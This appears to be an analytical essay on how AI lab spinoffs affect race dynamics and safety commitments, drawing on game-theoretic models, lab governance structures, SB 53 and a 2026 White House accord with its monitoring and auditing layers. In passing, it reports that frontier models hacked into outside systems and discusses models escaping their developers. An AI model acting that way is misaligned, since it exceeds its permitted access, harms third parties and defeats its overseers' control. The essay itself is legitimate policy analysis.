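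Google let Shazeer go and then spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought him back, whereas with Dean it bought a share at the beginning. Suppose a spinoff has a one-in-four chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing, so that it is worth 50 on average and a 10 per cent share costs the parent 5. If the spinoff succeeds and takes 20 of the parent's business, the share is then worth 20 and covers the loss. If it fails, the parent loses 5 but has no new competitor. On average the parent makes no profit on the share, so the share insures it against competition from the spinoff but does not compensate it for losing the researchers.

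Alphabet's stake probably gives it little insurance. If the reported valuation of about $10 billion is right, the investors in the December round together got at most about 12 per cent of the company. Alphabet was one of six firms named in the round, so it may have received only a few per cent, unless it got more when the company launched. On the numbers above, a 2 per cent stake would cover 4 of the 20.

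The friendly separation may be worth more to Alphabet than the shares. Alphabet can stay on good terms with people whose work it may want to license or buy, and it avoids a lawsuit that would have looked bad to its remaining researchers. Dean also gains some protection against claims under the corporate opportunity doctrine, since Alphabet would find it hard to object to a project it has invested in.

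This kind of investment, like a buy-back, gives the next group of Google researchers more reason to leave. But they could probably raise the money without Alphabet, given how many investors Discovery Loop has.

OpenAI supported the departure of Anthropic's founders in 2020 but is not known to have taken a stake in their company. Anthropic is now valued at nearly $1 trillion, so a 1 per cent stake would be worth almost $10 billion. LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leaders over the direction of research. Meta took a middle course, saying it planned to partner with his lab, Axios reported.

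### Do these labs speed up the race?

Most of the new labs cannot train a frontier model with the money they first raised. Axios reported in late 2025 that a single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon cost nearly $1 billion. At the higher price, Discovery Loop's round would pay for about one run, with little left for salaries, failed experiments or serving customers. Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025, might afford one or two. Thinking Machines might afford several if it raises $5 billion or more.

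The gap in computing power for research is smaller than these sums suggest. Sutskever argued in the same podcast that the big labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and develop products, while his company can put nearly all of its own into research. This helps a lab looking for a new idea, but not much if progress still depends mainly on training larger models. A lab that finds a better idea will also eventually need the chips to use it.

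Several of the new labs have goals other than building a better chatbot. AMI Labs is trying to build models that capture cause and effect in the physical world, Ineffable Intelligence wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human text, and Periodic Labs is working on autonomous laboratories. For now, these labs probably slightly reduce competition in language models, because they employ people who would otherwise be working on them. If one of their methods succeeds, the large labs will copy it quickly.

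Discovery Loop could matter sooner, although it has only 43 employees. Its AI agents propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again, starting with the company's own machine-learning systems. Dean writes that the company has run more than 5,000 of these improvement loops and is at least ten times as productive per person as other organisations, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. The number of loops does not measure improvement. But if the approach works, it would speed up AI research, and a lab with more chips could gain more from it than Discovery Loop does. The company has begun sharing early results with a small group of other companies.

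The raids have also moved people to labs at the frontier. Tulloch left Thinking Machines when it had no model of its own and stayed at Meta until it had launched Muse, and Zoph now works on Gemini. Thinking Machines has added one more competitor, but its former co-founders may so far have done more to speed up the labs that hired them.

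## Whether more labs make the race faster or less safe

Anthropic began as a spinoff and reached the frontier, and several of the labs founded since 2024 hope to do the same. Researchers have built mathematical models of race dynamics, meaning how each lab's speed and caution depend on how close its rivals are. In most of these models, adding a lab makes a disaster more likely. But the models add the lab without removing anyone from existing ones, whereas a spinoff takes its founders from a lab that is already racing.

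### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

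A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Each of the n teams chooses a safety level s, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Winning is worth se more to a team than another team winning at the same safety level, where e measures how much it minds losing to that team. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and the cut makes disaster more likely by ε in that case, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and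 teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. Extra teams don't change the gain, but they shrink the loss, because each team is less likely to win and so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second-best team divided by e. These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

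| Which capabilities a team knows | Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| None | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in every row, but it can fall when skill matters much more. With μ = 5, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

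A spinoff that follows a quarrel may increase enmity between teams as well as the number of teams. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know nothing about capabilities and enmity is 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent. If enmity also rises to 1, the risk is 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing teams would reduce the risk only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities, but the founders of a spinoff remember their former lab's capabilities very well.

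### Adding labs to a contest with shared risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast labs choose to go during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is none, each lab keeps a value B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

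Most of the model's numbers come from a scenario rather than from measurement. Gan takes several of them from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which has three labs, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capabilities, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The calibration therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this hard, but it can't show that they do.

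A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by enough. Hazard here means the risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and derives it for N labs as

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB),

where r is the monthly discount rate and κ is the strength of the contest. The term Nr reflects the fact that each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The other term is the reward for taking the prize from N − 1 rivals. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and Π three times as large as B, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Labs that had to follow a common rule would accept a month's delay for only 0.25 per cent. Under such a rule, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

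| Labs | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle, hazard per lab fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

The research shares and chances of catastrophe in the table correspond to the first hurdle column. They are based on the assumption that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are, so each lab is less dangerous when there are four than when there are three. This assumption isolates the effect on incentives, but it is hard to believe as a description of the danger, because a fourth lab training its own frontier model is one more place where something can go wrong.

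Gan also works out a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard. The hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, because each additional lab makes the prize harder to win and a smaller part of the industry's value. Each lab's research share can therefore fall as labs are added. Five labs face the same hurdle as two, so each lab goes no faster than it would if there were only two, but the five together create two and a half times as much hazard.

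Going from three labs to four would leave the total hazard unchanged only if each lab cut its own hazard by a quarter. In the calibration, that would require each lab to more than halve its research share, but the hurdle falls only from 8.3 to 8.0 per cent, far too little to cause such a cut. Total risk rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, though this is a numerical result and not a theorem.

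Several assumptions carry the result:

- Each new lab has as much computing power and as good a technology as the others. Few spinoffs do.
- Safety research keeps producing knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. Without this, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.
- Labs can't change how much they spend on safety. When Gan imposes a 25 per cent safety share on three racing labs, the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but the labs also race harder.
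- The strength of the contest stays the same when a lab joins. Nobody has measured it, and halving it cuts the three-lab risk from 75 to 49 per cent.
- Labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't respond when a rival pulls ahead or slows down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the last of these assumptions. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when they race and by 10 per cent when they keep pace with safety knowledge, they are better off keeping pace together when racing carries a hazard of at least 10 per cent a year. Each is still tempted to run ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the risk is low, that racing can't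 last when it is high, and that either outcome is possible in between.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals usually increases the danger, because teams choose their level of safety only once and have a reason to cut it if they know a rival is close. Researchers who move between labs spread information about what each lab can do, which would help sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but would usually reduce safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. Real labs react to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model on this point. But their model has only two firms, so it can't show how a third would affect restraint.

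### What the models leave out about spinoffs

Gan's model adds labs without taking anything from the existing ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and find that adding firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. A spinoff falls between the two models. It takes experienced people from an existing lab, which loses their skills at least until others learn their work, but it also brings in money that investors might not have given to the old lab.

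Whether the extra money is dangerous depends on how many firms are racing. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of it on precautions, but beyond a critical number of firms it makes a disaster more likely. Beyond that number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A researcher who is afraid of AI could found a lab for the same reason.

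Founders who leave also take knowledge with them. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, so labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Staff who change jobs spread discoveries more slowly and less completely than publication would. These leaks weaken a lab's reason to race by reducing what it gains from a discovery, but they also help the labs behind it catch up. The second effect is probably stronger, because a lab still gets a year's head start from a discovery that takes a year to leak.

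These models also treat labs as equally willing to take risks for the same reward. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, a careful spinoff that overtakes a careless lab could reduce the danger even though it adds a competitor. Whether a spinoff can do this is the main point in dispute over Anthropic's founding, and these models can't settle it because they leave out differences in how careful labs are.

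### How a spinoff can use up a leader's lead

Suppose a lab could build a dangerously capable model in month 24, and its nearest rival could do so in month 36. The leader can spend 12 months making the model safe and still release it first. If some of its researchers then leave to start a spinoff, the loss might delay the leader to month 27, and the spinoff, which has to buy chips and hire staff, might build its own model in month 31. Both are slower than the original lab would have been, but the leader's margin has fallen to 4 months.

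| What happens | Leader is ready | Next lab is ready | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | Month 24 | Month 36 (old rival) | 12 months |
| The spinoff stays close behind | Month 27 | Month 31 (spinoff) | 4 months |
| The spinoff never catches up | Month 27 | Month 36 (old rival) | 9 months |
| The researchers join the old rival | Month 27 | Month 33 (old rival) | 6 months |

If the leader always uses its whole margin, the close spinoff brings the release forward from month 36 to month 31. Safety research can continue during the three months the leader lost, but months near the end may be worth more. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that safety work is particularly valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, when researchers can study the dangerous models themselves. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case,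 if a 12-month lead is just long enough for complete safety, a 4-month lead allows only a third of that safety, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 67 per cent.

A spinoff that never catches up has a much milder effect. The first dangerous model arrives three months later, and the leader still has a nine-month lead. If it uses all nine months, the release comes in month 36, the same as without the split. The split could even be a gain if the leader was never going to use most of its lead. But if the departures delayed the leader by more than 12 months, the old rival would build a dangerous model first, and it might be less careful.

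The spinoff's effect also depends on whether the leader would have waited. A leader that planned only two months of extra testing can still do it if the spinoff is four months behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. A real leader stands to lose revenue each month it waits, and may prefer to extend its lead.

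Chinese labs also limit the margin. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese lab would be ready in month 32, the leader in the example had a margin of only 8 months, so a close spinoff reduces it by half rather than two-thirds. But a slower American lab could also slow its Chinese competitors because, as AI Futures Project points out, they would have weaker American models to steal or distil (use the models' output to train their own).

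Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, neither 12 months nor 4 would be nearly enough, and preventing spinoffs would do little good without an international agreement.

### The case for having several labs

More labs can try more approaches, which raises the chance that at least one finds a reliable way to control advanced AI. If three labs each have an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. This helps most when one success is enough and other labs can copy it. But more labs also do the most harm when one lab's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of the three has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent.

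A spinoff adds less variety than these figures suggest if its founders keep using their old lab's methods. Labs that use a different method, such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, add the most variety but contribute the least to the current race.

Labs may compete on safety as well as speed. Forethought suggests that they might examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products for customers who can tell the difference. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why this may not be enough. Markets discourage accidents that harm a company's own customers, who can go elsewhere, but do much less to prevent a catastrophe that mostly harms other people. Safety research also helps competitors who didn't pay for it, so each lab has a reason to do too little of it.

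A careful lab can also influence the others by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize and is limited even when it is favourable. If one of three labs almost stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. This is also the effect of a racing lab becoming careful, whereas founders who leave to start a careful lab leave the racing lab in place.

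The strongest argument for having several labs is that a single one could concentrate too much power. Forethought argues that if one project did all of the West's work on AGI, there would be no competing lab with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project could keep its best models for itself, because it would not need to sell them to keep up with rivals. Its leaders might also find it easier to make a model secretly loyal to them, since fewer outsiders would know how to detect this. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of a country.

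Forethought's best guess is that merging frontier AI projects would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also argues that having several projects could remove much of the worry about one dominant project.

This is a convincing argument against having only one lab, but it weakens as the number of labs grows. A second lab ends a monopoly, while a sixth adds little to the check that the first five provide. If each lab carries its own hazard, the sixth still adds to the danger. More labs also mean more targets for thieves, although Forethought notes that a single large project would attract more serious attacks. And a new lab spreads power between companies but not within them, as Murati's control of Thinking Machines shows.

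### Comparing the models with the cases

Labs have often behaved as the models predict when competitors were close. The reportedly rushed launch of ChatGPT, the exceptions that three labs added to their safety frameworks, and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause support the view that competition makes labs less cautious. These cases don't show that spinoffs were necessary for this effect, since the exceptions would apply equally to a competitor that had developed inside Google or in China.

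The number of labs also can't explain why some of them slowed down in 2026, when there were more labs than ever. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic later delayed its next training run without any such incident. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits these events better than a count of labs does, because its firms are more willing to hold back when the danger is greater. A public pause may also make it easier for a competitor to pause.

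Measuring how a spinoff changed the pace of AI requires knowing how fast AI would have advanced without it, and growth in computing power alone makes that very hard to estimate. In Gan's calibration, going from two labs to three raises each lab's research share from 11 to 50 per cent, which makes progress at a given level of capability about 2.1 times as fast. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, and 13 months of growth has the same effect. An observer who saw progress double in speed over a year could not tell from this alone whether a new lab had caused it.

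It is also hard to tell from the historical record whether more labs speed up progress. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) cites a finding by Ho and colleagues that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic had released Claude 3 the month before, so more competition might have contributed. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines can't have contributed, because neither had been founded yet. Labs were also using more chips and better training methods by then, which could also explain the faster pace.

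Capital has grown at the same time. According to *Two Anthropics*, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Some of this capital pays for faster progress, but investors also provide it because they expect fast progress. They fund spinoffs for the same reason, so the number of labs and the speed of AI progress could rise together even if new labs had no effect on speed.

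Competition with China may also drive the race. If labs agree with Treasury Secretary Bessent that they can't pause because China won't, they might race just as hard with fewer American competitors. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not waste it, though as an American lab it has a commercial interest in this view. Axios reports that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, which could shorten the time between breakthroughs however many labs there are.

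The release records that could help settle the dispute over Anthropic would avoid part of this problem, because computing power, investment and Chinese competition hardly change within the few days when a lab decides to cut its tests short. But they would show only how a spinoff affected one release, not whether the lab made up for the lost testing later or how much sooner the next generation of models arrived.

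## How safety commitments can outlast the people who made them

Competition gives a lab reasons to loosen its safety commitments, and departures remove some of the people who would have objected. A commitment is more likely to survive if the lab needs an outsider's consent to change it, and if someone outside can enforce it. It may also have to withstand a mass exit. In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power it needed but still gave way when the staff threatened to leave.

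| Device | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Would a mass exit defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safer rival | OpenAI | Nobody outside | Yes, because assisting a rival takes staff |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control of the company | OpenAI, by agreement with two state attorneys general | The Foundation and the attorneys general | It could force out leaders or directors, but could not release a halted model |
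| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large majority of shareholders, among others | Mainly the trustees, through the directors they choose | Not legally, but the directors would feel the pressure |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators, or Congress by overriding it | California's attorney general | No, though fewer insiders would be left to report problems |
| The White House accord of 2026 | The companies that signed | Nobody | Partly, because it relies on internal safety teams |
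| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's leaders | Nobody outside | A threat to leave could shorten it |

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. If the lab in second place kept such a promise, the leader could spend more time on safety without fear of losing its lead.

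OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was. The most obvious candidate, Anthropic, was founded by people who had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. A lab that thinks it is ahead also never has to consider stepping aside. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios, and its main American rivals were only months apart. OpenAI is not known to have offered to step aside for any of them.

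OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 without this promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Nobody outside the company could stop the change. The staff could probably have defeated the promise too, since assisting a rival, unlike stopping, requires people who are willing to do the work. Within days of OpenAI's board discussing a merger with Anthropic in 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to join Microsoft.

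A contract is more binding than a charter, but the parties can still agree to end it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracked the clause's wording over time, reports that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026). Only the two companies had a say in dropping the clause, although the public had an interest in who would control AGI. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI had already shortened the mission statement in its tax filings to one sentence in 2024, removing any mention of safety.

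### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors and to remove them at any time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

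The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. They let it go ahead on several conditions. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety and security committee of the Foundation can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

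OpenAI cannot drop these conditions as easily as it dropped the charter promise, because it made the agreement with two officials who lose nothing if its staff leave. But the officials can act only on what they know, and voters may replace them with people who care less about AI. If they do nothing, outsiders have few ways to make them act. The Foundation is also less separate from the company than it sounds. Almost all of its directors sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, and the conditions required only that at least two of them not do so within a year.

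The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $364 billion, before allowing for any shares issued since the restructuring. In 2023 a director could argue that letting OpenAI collapse was consistent with its mission. That would be harder now, because a collapse would also destroy most of the Foundation's money for charitable work.

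The committee could probably halt a single release more easily than the board could dismiss a popular chief executive. Employees who resigned over the halt could not legally take the model with them, though they could help a competitor build a similar one. OpenAI's own leaders decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, so that decision does not show whether the committee could halt a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

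The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, a number that rises in stages to a majority. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

The trustees keep these votes no matter how many employees leave. But they cannot order a pause themselves. To get one, they would have to appoint directors willing to overrule the company's managers. Those directors could face the same choice as OpenAI's board in 2023, between insisting on a decision and keeping the staff. The choice might be harder at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several senior researchers are founders who have already left one lab together.

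Shareholders can also alter the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees, according to Anthropic's 2023 description. The required majority would rise as the trustees gained more power. Anthropic called this a failsafe, since nobody had tried such a structure before. The Trust can therefore protect safety commitments from a few impatient investors, but not if nearly all shareholders want to change it.

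Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by late November 2026, after an initial offering at $83 each, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If a change to the Trust needs a majority of all shares, as some changes at Tesla did, listing makes it harder to pass because many small shareholders never vote. But directors who support a pause can now see investors' reaction in the share price within minutes. Employees can also sell their shares more easily once any restrictions after the offering expire, so they give up less by leaving.

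Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, they can sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit against its public purpose, but they normally need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At a company worth $1 trillion, the minimum stake therefore falls from $20 billion to $2 million. Such a case would still be hard to win, because directors have wide discretion over how to balance the two.

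Investors who want faster development have already been warned about the risks. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion but also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Transparency and whistleblower law

Safety requirements set by law still apply when a lab's staff or shareholders threaten to leave. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company worth $1 trillion.

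California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a lab to ignore its own safety framework, but leaves most of the framework's content to the lab. If a lab makes an important change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can therefore still abandon a promise if it does so openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

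The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The lab may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with the power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Roughly speaking, a risk counts as catastrophic under the law if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously.

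These limits leave many people out. Robinson's work on safety reports at OpenAI would probably have qualified him for this protection, but Coxon's work on pre-training at Anthropic might not have. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly if they report a breach of the law, and much dangerous AI work is legal. Neither law gives people a general right to publish a lab's secrets on social media.

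SB 53 gives the employees it covers less need to quit in order to raise safety concerns. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A covered employee whose warning is dismissed can take it to the attorney general and keep their job, provided the warning meets the law's test. If the whole safety team resigns, the law remains in force, but fewer people inside the lab know what to report.

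Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require them at every frontier lab. The evaluators would stay if the staff left, but the lab can ask them to leave until such a law exists.

### Promises that depend on rivals

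Some commitments are weak even if everyone who made them stays. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

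The exception makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, withholding a similar model prevents less harm. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a model that escapes its developers adds danger even if another has already escaped.

A new lab makes it more likely that someone will trigger the exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has three rivals and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards this year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If a less cautious spinoff with a 30 per cent chance joins them, the figure falls to 51 per cent. A careful spinoff would lower it less but could not raise it, because a single such release by any rival triggers the exception.

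The careless rival may also come from the lab that made the promise. Shazeer left Google because it would not release his chatbot. If a founder like him reached the frontier today and released a dangerous model, the founder's former lab could cite that release as a reason to relax its own rules. This possibility strengthens a founder's threat to leave because the lab is too cautious. The lab's leaders may expect to loosen their safeguards eventually if the founder leaves, so they may decide to loosen them now and keep the founder.

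### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and give an independent committee of the board responsibility for the whole system. They should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems, as models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had done that summer.

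The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu. The text leaves room to turn the measures into law later.

If the companies keep their word, the outside auditor and the board committee should survive a wave of resignations better than the internal team would. But none of the labs founded since 2024 has signed, so a founder who leaves to start one has not made even a moral commitment.

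The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model labs would use part of any improvement in safety to race faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and three racing labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent.

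### Anthropic's training delay

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he said the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close American labs are in the race.

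Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the six-week delay to the training run would postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can make up much of the lost time.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If it applied throughout the takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would come about four weeks later.

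Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

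In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer of a six-week delay to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, responded to the focus on the delay by pointing out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move could slow the company for longer than the delay will, though it is just as easy to reverse.

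Investors did not seem worried. Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. They had fallen below the offer price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes. It still suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders, but the directors cannot infer from it how shareholders would react to a year-long delay.

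### One rule for every lab

A rule that applied to every lab would keep a careless spinoff from weakening its old lab's promises. A founder could not escape the rule's limits by leaving, because they would also apply at the new company. The old lab could no longer cite a competitor's lower legal standard as a reason to lower its own.

A rule that applies to every lab also removes the reward for getting ahead, because no lab loses ground by waiting if they all wait. In Gan's calibration, even a rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

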